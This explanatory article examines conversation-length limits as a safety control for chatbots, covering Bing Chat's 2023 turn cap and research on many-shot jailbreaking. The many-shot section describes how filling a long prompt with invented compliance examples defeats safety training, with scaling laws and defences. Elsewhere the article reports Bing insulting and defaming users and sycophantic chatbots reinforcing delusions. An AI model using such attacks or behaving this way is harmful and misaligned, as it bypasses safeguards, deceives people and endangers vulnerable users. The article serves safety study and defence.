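# Limiting interaction length as a safety control for deployed language models

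## What can be limited, and how length could lead to harm

Limiting interaction length is a safety control for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The company that runs the model restricts how many messages a user can exchange with it in one conversation, how much text the model takes into account, or how long a user can spend with it in a day. The idea comes from the common observation that a chatbot that behaves well early in a conversation sometimes behaves worse much later, when it may go along with a request it refused before or agree with a user's delusion. Ending the conversation early should prevent harm that would only occur later. Microsoft acted on that reasoning in February 2023, when it limited Bing Chat to five turns per session. Other limits now apply to minors, to users of companion chatbots and to agents, models that use tools and take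 many steps towards a goal with little human input.

Length limits are an alternative to two other controls. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and to respond carefully to people at risk. Conversation-level monitoring assesses the whole session instead of each message separately. A length limit requires neither a new model nor a reliable monitor, and a company can switch it on within days. However, it cuts off every long conversation, and most of those are presumably harmless.

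### Turns, tokens and sessions

A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable chatbot behaviour, counts turns this way, though some researchers call the same thing a round. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts one token at about three-quarters of an English word. A conversation with fewer turns can use more tokens, since a single turn can contain a pasted book and a hundred turns of small talk may come to a few thousand words.

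The context window is the most text, counted in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory. The model receives the earlier exchange again with each new message, so its input grows every turn. The largest windows of Anthropic's models now hold a million tokens, roughly 750,000 English words, and few chat users will ever fill one. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall decline as the token count grows, a problem engineers call context rot, so quality can suffer well before the window is full.

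A session is one conversation or agent run, from its start until something clears its context. A reset clears the context and starts a new session, which may open with a summary of the old one. Compaction replaces earlier text with a shorter version so that the same session can continue. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a form in which Claude summarizes the older turns and the application may keep the latest ones word for word. OpenAI offers developers a similar function. Some chat interfaces instead drop the oldest text from the context window first.

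Opening a new chat used to be a full reset, but memory across sessions has changed that. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 announcement, describes a background process that draws on a user's past chats so that new ones "start from shared context rather than from scratch". Deleting the old chat may not help either, because a memory that ChatGPT saved from it can remain, according to OpenAI's help pages.

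### Four kinds of limit

A turn cap is a fixed maximum number of turns in one session. A context cap limits the text given to the model to less than the model could accept. For example, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, Claude Sonnet 5 has a window of a million tokens in the Cowork product, but the software compacts the conversation at 500,000. A time or session cap limits a user's hours, messages or sessions in a day. A break reminder suggests that the user pause but does not stop the conversation.

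These limits act on different things, so it is easy to pick the wrong one. A limit can reduce the text accumulated in the context, the number of attempts (chances for the model to fail or for a user to get around a refusal), or the user's exposure to the chatbot.

| Limit | Accumulated text | Number of attempts | User's exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn cap | Cleared at every restart | Falls only if the user does not come back | Falls only if the user does not come back |
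| Context cap | Held below a ceiling | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Time or session cap | Unchanged if the user can resume an old session | Falls | Falls |
| Break reminder | Unchanged | Falls only if the user heeds it | Falls only if the user heeds it |

Total time spent with a chatbot does not determine context length. Six hours of use split into seventy short sessions never produces a long context, while a user limited to one hour a day may still build up a very long one by returning to the same conversation each day.

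### Four ways that length could matter

The model may imitate what its context already contains. Through in-context learning, a model picks up patterns from examples in its context with no change to its weights. This is normally useful, but the model can also pick up patterns from bad examples, including its own. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) planted wrong answers in conversations as the assistant's earlier replies, then asked the question again. On geometry problems, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 37% on average. With three smaller models, one planted mistake cut accuracy by 10 to 42% and five cut it by 24 to 62%. The models often copied the mistake, which after ten repetitions made up 75% to 99% of the wrong answers from seven small models. On controversial claims, the three large models departed from their usual stance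 in under 5% of replies by default, in 18% when the user argued the other side, and in 28% when the opposite view appeared as the model's own earlier answer.

None of that separates the effect of a long context's content from the effect of its length. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did so in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, named one word per turn, and asked for a running total. They then altered the history of earlier answers. The largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100 when every earlier answer was correct, but accuracy at that turn fell as the share of errors in the history grew. Removing the history reduced the effect, which is direct evidence that a reset can interrupt this cause. Versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before answering stayed accurate even when the whole history was wrong. Such reasoning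 may not protect every model, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had an allowance for it in the experiments of Nam and colleagues and still lost accuracy. Attackers can exploit the same tendency by filling a long prompt with invented examples of compliance, and the strength of this attack grows as a power law in the number of examples.

Chatbots may also follow early instructions less closely as a conversation goes on. Companies steer a chatbot with a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the user's first message. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts and tested one of them at every round. LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5 drifted from their instructions within eight rounds, and the LLaMA model gradually adopted the other copy's instructions.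 Newer models drift more slowly. In *SEQUOR* (2026), Canaverde, Alves and colleagues gave eleven models a single instruction on style or format at the start of a 50-turn conversation. The rate at which the models followed it dropped by 26% on average between the first turn and the last, and the best model's rate dropped by no more than 12%. When the simulated user replaced the instruction with a new one, accuracy returned to its first-turn level without restarting the conversation, though it then often fell faster than before. Restating instructions during a conversation may therefore provide some of the benefits of a turn cap with much smaller drawbacks.

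The usual explanation is dilution. A model spreads its attention over all the text in its context, and a fixed prompt becomes a smaller share of that text as the context grows. If attention were uniform, a 500-token instruction would receive half of it at 1,000 tokens and 1% at 50,000. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) put identical text after two different prompts and measured how much the model's internal states still differed. In small trained models, the difference shrank roughly as t^−α, where t is the number of tokens since the prompt and α was between about 0.55 and 0.7. At that rate, ten times as much text leaves between a fifth and somewhat over a quarter of the original difference. Xiang also proves that the influence must eventually vanish, but the proof applies only at lengths far beyond those measured. The details are unsettled, since Li and colleagues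 found that attention to the system prompt stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns, which uniform dilution does not predict. Dilution also acts on instructions in the context, whereas safety training is in the model's weights. A long conversation therefore has to weaken safety training in some other way, such as through imitation.

The third possibility is that more turns give the model more chances to fail, even if the model itself doesn't change. *Stop Listening to Me!* (2026) put medical questions to models and suggested a wrong answer at each turn. Each suggestion had some chance of making the model switch to it, and these chances compounded. Llama 3 70B scored 17, 29 and 17 percentage points lower on three sets of questions than when it answered in one go.

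Finally, the change may happen in the user, who grows more attached or more convinced. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Separation distress, measured as sadness when conversations ended, rose by about 1.9 points a week on a 100-point scale, and rose faster when the chatbot sought a relationship with the user. Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. The effect is small, but a turn cap would not have prevented it, because every conversation was already short.

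Conviction is harder to study because researchers cannot ethically induce delusions. For *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) fitted a statistical model to 390,447 messages from the chat logs of nineteen people who had shown delusional thinking. A delusional message from the user had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot's replies, while the chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. The largest accumulated influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its own later ones. On average, it roughly tripled the odds that the next reply would endorse a delusion. A reset could interrupt this influence, at least where memory does not carry it over, but would leave the user's belief unchanged. The sample is tiny, many participants came from a support group for people who felt chatbots had harmed them, and the method shows which messages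 predict later ones, not what causes them.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reports a simulation in which a perfectly rational user began undecided about a claim and talked to a chatbot for 100 rounds. Sycophantic chatbots, which favour what the user already believes, drove some of these users to 99% confidence in a falsehood. An impartial chatbot almost never did so over the same number of rounds, which suggests that length alone is not enough to cause this harm. If so, a cap would limit the damage, while training the sycophancy out of the model would remove its source.

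### The risk per turn

Whether short sessions are safer depends on how risk is spread over a conversation. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), a study of how long models stick to a correct answer under pressure, borrows the right concept from survival statistics. The hazard h(t) is the risk that the first failure comes at turn t, given that none has come before. The chance of at least one failure in n turns is then

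1 − (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(n)).

Two invented cases illustrate how session length can affect risk. In the first, every turn carries a 0.1% risk of failure, so 100 turns carry a 1 − 0.999^100 = 9.5% chance of at least one failure, whether they occur in one session or ten. In the second, the risk at each turn is 0.01% times the turn number within the session, so it reaches 1% at turn 100. One session of 100 turns then carries about a 40% chance of at least one failure. Ten sessions of 10 turns carry about a 5.4% chance in total, because the risk returns to 0.01% at the start of each session and never exceeds 0.1%.

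| How the user spends 100 turns | Constant risk per turn | Risk rising with turn number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 session of 100 | 9.5% | 40% |
| 2 sessions of 50 | 9.5% | 23% |
| 5 sessions of 20 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 10 sessions of 10 | 9.5% | 5.4% |
| 20 sessions of 5 | 9.5% | 3.0% |

A per-session cap therefore helps when risk rises with depth and a reset lowers it again. If the risk rises because the user is becoming more convinced, or because the product's memory carries the earlier material forward, the first turn of the second session behaves like turn 11, and ten short sessions carry the same 40% risk as one long one. A cap can also work more crudely, by reducing total use. If users leave for good after ten turns, the risk in the constant-risk case falls from 9.5% to 1%, but only because they take ninety fewer turns. A limit on total time or messages works in this way, even if late turns are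 no worse than early ones.

Measured hazards often rise with interaction length. Sinha and colleagues note that a model with constant accuracy p at each step would complete t steps without error with probability p^t, so at 99% accuracy its chance of an error-free run would drop below half after 69 steps. In the running-total task, Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first step but fell below half within 15 turns, and its accuracy on individual turns got worse as the task went on. *IHBench* (2026), which tests voice agents on structured tasks, found that success declined with depth in 24 of 26 configurations. Over twenty turns, the odds of success fell by about 65% for the average open-weight model and about 27% for the average closed one, while GPT Realtime 1.5 and GPT Realtime 2, both from OpenAI, showed no decline. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) found that the effect depended on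 the model and the type of conversation. As conversations with misleading content grew longer, one model became less accurate and less willing to say it did not know. DeepSeek's accuracy held up in those conversations and improved with length in another type. Where risk falls as a conversation goes on, frequent restarts increase the overall risk because they return the user to the early turns, where risk is highest.

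These experiments mostly measure how often models give wrong answers or neglect instructions. They make it plausible that the risk of safety failures also rises as interactions get longer, but they don't show how steeply it rises for any particular harm.

### Restarts and lost warning signs

Turn caps restrict casual users more than users who are determined to get around them. Someone who reaches a cap while trying to get around a refusal can immediately open a new session and paste in whatever worked before, so the cap delays them by only a few seconds. A casual user who reaches the same cap may stop for the evening.

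A reset also erases warning signs. The text that pulls a model off course is often the same text that would alert the model or a monitor to the problem, such as a mention of suicide an hour earlier or a string of refused requests that changes the meaning of an innocent-looking question. OpenAI's safety summaries for ChatGPT are meant to reduce this loss of context. Agents can also lose the record of their own mistakes, even though the mistakes may persist in a file or an account. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which deleting a failed step and retrying from a clean context made an agent more likely to repeat the failed call than other treatments did, and did not raise its success rate.

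*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) covers nineteen heavy chatbot users whose logs contain 4,761 conversations, about 250 each. The median conversation had 14 messages, or around seven turns, so a cap of ten turns would have left more than half of them unaffected. But the average was over 80 messages, which implies that the longer half of the conversations contained more than nine-tenths of all messages. The cap would therefore have interrupted most of what these people wrote and read. Whether that would have helped depends on what they did next, and people who had already started so many conversations might well have started another.

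### Three questions for any limit

The usual measure of whether risk rises with conversation length is the safe-response rate, the share of replies that a human or automated judge labels safe. A rate that falls as conversations get longer suggests that risk is rising, but long conversations differ from short ones in more than length. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that safety declined when a user kept pursuing a harmful aim, but cautions that the study does not show length alone to be the cause, since the user's persistence increased along with length. Experiments that hold the number of turns fixed and change their content provide stronger evidence.

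Whether a limit helps depends on how length leads to harm. A cap on turns or context can break a loop in which the model imitates earlier parts of the conversation, and a reset puts an instruction that has lost influence back at the start of a short context. Neither does much about attachment that builds over weeks, but a daily limit at least restricts how much someone uses the model over that time. If the chance of failure is the same at every turn, only less use or a better model will reduce the total number of failures.

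When a long session is reset, the user has to supply its useful context again, such as half-finished code, a student's earlier errors or the details of a legal problem. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Context windows* warned that a smaller window may make it harder for a model to stay coherent over an extended conversation. The loss can also be close to nothing. Nam and colleagues open with a user whose chatbot keeps proposing the same failed fix for a piece of code, and who gets a working fix after giving up and starting a new session.

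## Bing Chat's five-turn limit in 2023

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine and opened it to a limited group of testers. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and could search the web before answering. According to *The new Bing* (2023), Microsoft's account of the product's safeguards, the model received the user's message, the recent conversation, Microsoft's system prompt and the top search results at each turn. More than a million people tried the chatbot in the first two weeks, as O'Brien reported in *Microsoft to launch Bing chatbot on smartphones after curbing its wayward A.I.* (2023).

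### The hostile replies

Some of those testers got hostile or emotional replies. In a long conversation with Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, the chatbot called itself Sydney, Microsoft's internal name for it. It told Roose that it loved him and that he was not happily married. Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses* also describes an exchange about the film *Avatar: The Way of Water*, in which the chatbot insisted that it was still 2022 and called the user "wrong, confused, and rude".

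Roose tried to change the subject by asking for help buying a rake. The chatbot gave a sensible list of things to consider and then went back to declaring its love, according to *How Microsoft's experiment in artificial intelligence tech backfired* (Allyn, 2023). The earlier messages were presumably still in the context, so changing the topic did not remove their influence.

An Associated Press reporter had a similar experience, according to NBC DFW's *Bing's AI Chatbot Has Insulted People's Looks and Compared Them to Hitler*. The chatbot compared the reporter to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin and claimed to have evidence tying the reporter to a murder in the 1990s. Allyn notes that it became hostile only after the reporter asked whether Microsoft should shut it down over its inaccuracies.

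### Microsoft's explanation

Microsoft responded on 15 February in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. It said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, replies could become repetitive or depart from the intended tone, and it gave two causes. Very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering. The model also sometimes mirrored the tone of the user's messages, though Microsoft said this took a lot of prompting and most people would not see it.

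The first cause depends directly on conversation length. gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* adds that the model sometimes could not tell its own answers apart from search results and the user's questions.

Mirroring depends more on what the user writes. A long conversation gives the chatbot more text to mirror, but a confrontational user could trigger the behaviour early. The Associated Press found the chatbot responding defensively after a handful of questions about its past mistakes. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told the agency that it was "disingenuous" to present the failures as a matter of tone when the chatbot could defame people or suggest that they harm others. He also pointed out that OpenAI had filtered ChatGPT's toxic output reasonably well. ChatGPT used similar technology and was far less likely to insult anyone, which suggests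 that better safeguards could have prevented much of the behaviour in conversations of any length.

Microsoft had not expected such conversations. Yusuf Mehdi, a vice president at the company, told Allyn that its developers had not held hours-long personal conversations with the chatbot before release. But Microsoft may have had some warning. Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* reports that users in India had posted similar complaints during a public test in November 2022.

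### How the cap worked

On 17 February, Microsoft announced a cap of 5 turns per session and 50 turns per day in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*. After the fifth turn, Bing prompted the user to start a new topic. To continue, the user had to click a broom icon, which cleared the context. Two days earlier, the company had been considering an optional tool for clearing the context.

The session cap addressed both causes Microsoft had given, since neither confusion nor mirroring could build up for more than five turns. Popular Science argued that the cap would also make it much harder to get around the chatbot's safeguards, since users had often needed a series of messages to do so. That holds for methods that need more than five turns in a row, but the daily cap still allowed ten full sessions back to back, so a user with a shorter method could try it ten times a day.

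The five-turn limit was also a third of the length at which Microsoft had said trouble began. The company did not explain why it set the limit so much lower. The Associated Press's experience of trouble after "a handful of questions" would have been a good reason, but that phrase may well mean five or fewer, in which case even this limit was too loose.

### What the usage figures leave out

Microsoft expected the cap to have little effect on users. It said in its announcement that the vast majority of testers found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions* (Comeau, 2023) reports a spokesperson's statement that 90% of sessions had fewer than 15 messages and less than 1% had 55 or more.

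These figures imply that a five-turn cap would cut short at least one session in ten, though they don't give the exact share. If 90% of sessions had fewer than 15 messages, about 10% had 15 or more. Fifteen messages make at least seven turns if Microsoft counted both sides of the conversation, and 15 turns if it counted only the user's side, so either way these sessions exceeded the new limit. The 1% figure makes the cap's effect look smaller because it covers only sessions at least about five times as long as the cap.

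Long sessions also make up a larger share of use than of sessions. Suppose that of 100 sessions, one has 50 messages, nine have 15, and the other 90 average six. The ten long sessions then contain 185 of the 725 messages, or about a quarter. The average of six is an assumption, but it fits a Microsoft post from March that reported roughly three chats per session and more than 45 million chats since launch. If "chats" there means turns, as it did in the company's posts about the limits, Bing had hosted about 15 million sessions in a month, one percent of which is 150,000 conversations.

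Judging the limit by these figures also assumes that the chatbot is a search tool, for which a quick answer is a success. Microsoft had already noticed people using it for "social entertainment" and for exploring subjects in general, and according to the March post, 15% of sessions generated new content. Someone revising a story over a dozen turns has more to lose from a reset than someone checking a fact, but session counts don't measure that difference. The counts also became less informative once the cap was in force, because a user who restarted twice to finish one task was now counted as three short sessions.

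Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* describes a social media backlash against the limit, and Microsoft acknowledged that many testers wanted longer chats back so that they could search more effectively. Others missed the chatbot's odd personality. Lesley Stahl, who tried it before and after the changes for CBS News' *The new world of AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, told Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, that it was no longer fun. Complaints about the lost personality are weak evidence that the chatbot became less useful, since Microsoft was trying to remove that personality. Bowden, in *Microsoft limits Bing AI chatbot to just 5 messages per topic*, expected the change not to matter much to most people.

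### From 5 turns to 30

The five-turn limit lasted four days. On 21 February, Microsoft raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day. In its announcement, *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions*, the company described the original cap as a response to "a handful of cases" and promised to bring back longer chats responsibly and to stop counting ordinary searches towards the daily total.

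Executives announced many of the later increases on Twitter. The daily limit rose to 100 turns on 24 February, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns*. On 7 March, Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, said the normal limits were 8 turns per session and 120 per day (OnMSFT, 2023). The next day, Mehdi announced 10 turns per session and cited "steady progress with quality of experience". Neowin's *Bing Chat increases individual chat turns sessions from 8 to 10* noted that he gave no specifics. On 13 March, Mehdi announced 15 turns per session, along with a change to the length of some replies (OnMSFT, 2023). Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023) covers the last two increases.

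| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day | Other changes at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 | Bing stops discussing itself |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 | Microsoft announces a test of selectable tones |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 | |
| By 7 March | 8 | 120 | Selectable tones, a turn counter and less "defensive" replies |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 | |
| 13 March | 15 | 150 | Shorter, quicker replies in one of the tones |
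| Mid-March | 20 | 200 | |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 | Users can resume conversations that had reached the old limit |

After 24 days, Microsoft raised the cap to 15 turns, the length it had originally identified as a problem, and soon raised it further. From then on, the cap allowed the sessions it had been meant to prevent. Either Microsoft had made the model more reliable in long sessions or it had decided that the remaining risk was acceptable.

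Microsoft also let users resume conversations that the February cap would have ended for good. In May, Microsoft (2023) announced chat history and persistent chats in place of single-use sessions. In its June release notes, the company wrote that users could return to conversations that had hit the old limit and pick up where they had left off.

By September, Parakhin was saying that the limit now served mainly to slow down bots and to remind people to start afresh when they changed topic (Search Engine Roundtable, 2023). He said that detecting a change of topic automatically would take an extra call to the model and slow the chatbot down. He also wrote that nobody reached 30 turns, which was probably not literally true, since about 1% of conversations in February had run to 50 messages or more. Despite the limit's new purpose, the February 2024 edition of Microsoft's safeguards document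 still listed it as the answer to "conversational drift", in almost the same words as in April 2023.

### Whether the cap reduced harmful replies

Smith told CBS News that the chatbot had gone wrong after two hours of a kind of prompting Microsoft had not anticipated, and that engineers fixed the problem within 24 hours. They did so partly by limiting the number of questions and the length of conversations. The cap ruled out another two-hour conversation in a single session, but it is much harder to say whether it reduced harmful replies overall, because Microsoft changed several other things in the same weeks.

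The most important accompanying change was a restriction on content. Bing stopped discussing itself on the day the cap began, according to Popular Science. The Star's *Microsoft Bing AI ends chat when prompted about ‘feelings’* (2023) reports that by the following week, Bing was ending conversations when a Bloomberg reporter's prompts mentioned "feelings" or "Sydney". The Associated Press's hostile exchange began with a question about the chatbot's own future, so the content restriction might have prevented it without a length limit. Roose's conversation would have triggered both the content restriction and the cap.

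Microsoft also worked on the two causes it had named. To reduce confusion, it gave the model a tagging system to keep track of who had said what, which took nothing away from users. gHacks links the gradual increases in the cap to this and other background changes. Around the start of March, when the cap was six turns, users gained some control over style through a choice of "Precise", "Balanced" and "Creative" tones. The Microsoft release notes that introduced the tones also list improvements to behaviour that had made replies "appear defensive or adversarial". If such replies were still occurring, short sessions had not been enough to stop them, but the notes do not give dates for the replies.

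Microsoft should have been able to measure the cap's effect by comparing harmful replies before and after 17 February, or at 5 turns and at 20. It had built a test in which an automated user held simulated conversations with Bing, and GPT-4 labelled the harmful ones. GPT-4 followed guidelines that Microsoft refined until the labels largely agreed with those of human reviewers. Microsoft said it updated and ran such measurements each time the product or its safeguards changed. Neither the April 2023 edition of the document nor the February 2024 one gives any results, and Microsoft's posts about the cap contain only usage figures. Researchers have since measured how other models' safety changes with conversation depth, but Microsoft published nothing comparable for Bing Chat.

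News coverage is not enough to establish the cap's effect. Mehdi called the incidents "a handful of examples out of many, many thousands", and with events that rare, a few weeks without reports could easily be due to chance. Fewer testers may also have been trying to provoke the chatbot once the novelty had worn off. The published evidence is not enough to separate the cap's effect from that of the other changes. A clean test would have randomly assigned testers to different caps while keeping the model and its other restrictions the same. Microsoft did vary the cap, raising it in steps from 5 turns to 30 between February and June, but it kept changing the chatbot at the same time.

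## Many-shot jailbreaking and the size of the context window

A model that reads many examples of bad behaviour in its prompt may start to imitate them, even if it would refuse the same request without them. Many-shot jailbreaking uses this tendency to get around a model's safety training, where a "shot" is one example. It is an extreme case of imitation through in-context learning, and it depends on how much text the model can take in at once.

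A turn cap does not prevent many-shot jailbreaking, because the attacker prepares the whole prompt in advance and sends it as a single message. Microsoft's limit of five turns would have allowed five attempts per session. A context cap does restrict the attack, which makes many-shot jailbreaking the clearest argument for having one.

### Anthropic's 2024 study

At the start of 2023, context windows held around 4,000 tokens, about the length of a long essay. By April 2024, some held a million or more, according to *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), Anthropic's summary of its research for general readers. In the full paper, also titled *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested whether longer context windows made models easier to attack. Their main targets were Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B.

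"Many-shot Jailbreaking" reports results on three kinds of task: requests for help with harmful activities such as disinformation, yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, and harmless questions that a jailbroken model would answer with an insult. On Claude 2.0, the attack failed with five examples in the prompt and worked consistently with 256. The rate of harmful replies to the requests for help was still rising at nearly 70,000 tokens, the length of the longest prompts tested. On the personality questions, about 128 examples were enough to make all five models adopt the harmful answers. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family needed fewer examples than smaller ones.

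Ordinary chat users had less opportunity to try this attack. Its simplest form required API access, because ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users insert invented exchanges into the conversation history.

### The power law

A success rate can stay at zero while an attack gets steadily closer to working. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of harmful replies. This is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a reply, so it falls as the reply becomes likelier. A probability of 1% gives an NLL of 4.6, and a probability of 50% gives 0.69. Averaged over many requests, it followed a power law:

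NLL = C·n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples. C sets the height of the curve, and α sets how fast the model learns from additional examples. The NLL never goes below K, however many examples the prompt contains.

To illustrate how a context cap affects this curve, take the invented values K = 0, α = 0.5 and C = 8. With 256 examples, the NLL is 8/16 = 0.5, so the harmful reply has a probability of e^−0.5, or 61%. If a cap leaves room for only 16 examples, the NLL rises to 8/4 = 2 and the probability falls to 13.5%. At roughly 270 tokens per example, as in Anthropic's longest prompts, this cap cuts the context from 70,000 tokens to about 4,400, which is close to the typical window of early 2023.

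These percentages make the most sense for short answers such as "yes" or "no". Any particular wording of a long reply is very improbable, so for long replies the NLL shows the trend but not the success rate.

Anil and colleagues found power laws of the same form on six harmless sets of questions, including trivia, logic and common-sense reasoning. They took this as evidence that the attack relies on the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning, which would make it hard to prevent the attack without damaging in-context learning.

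Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, studied how many-shot jailbreaking works inside two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They tracked how each model represented a fixed harmful request as they put more examples before it. After one example, the representation was still close to those of other harmful requests. It moved progressively closer to those of harmless requests after two, four and eight examples, and was among them after 16. They interpret each example as acting like a small step of harmful training that lasts only while the model processes the prompt. The mathematics behind this interpretation is approximate, but the gradual drift suggests that there is no natural threshold at which to set a cap.

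### Why fine-tuning only postponed the problem

Developers can also try to change the curve through training. Anil and colleagues measured the curve during ordinary safety training, with both supervised fine-tuning (training on example replies) and reinforcement learning (rewarding good replies). They then trained models specifically to resist the attack, using prompts with up to ten examples. In each case C rose, but α did not fall and K did not change significantly. The models became harder to jailbreak with a few examples, but adding examples remained just as effective at lowering the NLL.

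In the illustration, doubling C to 16 lowers the probability at 256 examples from 61% to 37%. The attacker can undo this by using four times as many examples, because the square root of four is two. Reducing α is harder to offset with more examples. The table gives the probability of the harmful reply before training, after training that doubles C, and after training that halves α.

| Examples | Approximate tokens | C = 8, α = 0.5 (before) | C = 16, α = 0.5 | C = 8, α = 0.25 |
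|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4,400 | 13.5% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 64 | 17,500 | 37% | 13.5% | 6% |
| 256 | 70,000 | 61% | 37% | 13.5% |
| 1,024 | 280,000 | 78% | 61% | 24% |
| 4,096 | 1.1 million | 88% | 78% | 37% |

At 16 examples, the two kinds of training look equally good. At 1,024, the chance of a harmful reply is 61% with one and 24% with the other. A developer who tests only short prompts therefore cannot tell a fix that holds for long prompts from one that doesn't. Between early 2023 and 2024, the largest context windows grew at least 250-fold, enough at α = 0.5 to cancel a nearly sixteenfold increase in C.

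The same arithmetic supports combining training with a cap. Doubling C alone leaves a probability of 37% at 256 examples, a cap of 16 examples alone leaves 13.5%, and the two together leave 1.8%. Anil and colleagues accept that raising C might be enough for products with a bounded context, but they caution that an attacker can combine many-shot jailbreaking with other methods, which lowers C again and lets a successful attack fit into a shorter prompt.

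### Whether length or content does the damage

In Anthropic's experiments, prompts with more examples were also longer. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, separated the effects of length and number of examples by filling contexts of the same length, up to 128,000 tokens, with different numbers of examples. They tested Llama and Qwen models on 50 clearly harmful requests. Success depended more on the length of the context than on the number of examples, and in the Llama models harmless examples worked at least as well as harmful ones. If that is right, a filter that looks for harmful text in the prompt could miss the attack, but a context cap would still limit it.

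However, when the prompt also contained instructions to misbehave, attack success typically peaked at around 500 to 1,000 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum length. A cap low enough to exclude prompts of a thousand tokens would be too low to be usable. With neutral instructions, success rose mainly near the maximum length, where a cap would help.

Imitation doesn't explain why harmless text should weaken refusals. *LongSafety* (2025), a test of safety with long documents, suggests that the document may distract the model from the harmfulness of the request or bring up related harmful knowledge. Kim and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B from before its instruction training. Harmful examples made it more likely to comply, and it resisted after harmless ones, much as Anthropic's explanation predicts. The trained version was more resistant to harmful examples but more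 vulnerable after harmless ones, so the training may have replaced one weakness with another.

### Defences that keep the context long

Anthropic had more success changing the prompt before it reached the model. In one setting, which used 205 examples and requests involving deception, adding warnings before and after the user's text cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Adding examples of refusals before the text cut it only to 54%. Anil and colleagues left for later work the question of how the warnings affect the model's usefulness in ordinary use.

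The position of the added text may explain much of the difference. Chen and colleagues added a single example of a refusal after the user's request, and the attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 63.5% to 4.2%. Putting the same example at the start of the prompt reduced the rate only to 58%, and putting it in the middle reduced it to 42.5%. The side effects were small. The average score on seven tests of ability fell from 33.9 to 33.6, refusals of harmless requests on one test rose from 9.0% to 9.2%, and each reply took about 0.05 seconds longer. Restating instructions late in a conversation works on a similar principle. The attacks in these tests predate the defence, though, so it may work less well against an attacker who knows about it.

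Training has also improved since 2024. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 prompts, a mixture of ordinary conversations and attacks followed by appropriate replies. They also tested removing from the user's text the hidden labels that mark who is speaking. Both measures reduced the effect of additional examples, and on some sets of requests fine-tuning eliminated it. With 48 examples in the prompt, the share of appropriate replies rose from about 55% to 98% on one set of harmful requests and from about 4% to 98% on the insult task.

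The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than the original and learned a new task from examples just as well. It did worse in ordinary long chats, where two AI judges preferred the original model's replies in 53% of comparisons and the fine-tuned model's in about 20%. None of the replies was truly inappropriate, and the difference seems to have been mostly stylistic.

These results contradict Anthropic's finding that fine-tuning leaves α unchanged. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference to their training data, which included attacks adapted to get around the removal of labels. Prompt length may be another reason. Anthropic trained on prompts with up to ten examples and tested with up to 30, so most of the test prompts were longer than any it trained on. Ackerman and Panickssery trained with up to 65 examples and tested with up to 48, all within 8,192 tokens. They estimate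 that on one set of requests, jailbreaks of the fine-tuned model would resume at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. A million-token window is about thirty times that size, so for that set at least, the training may also have postponed the problem.

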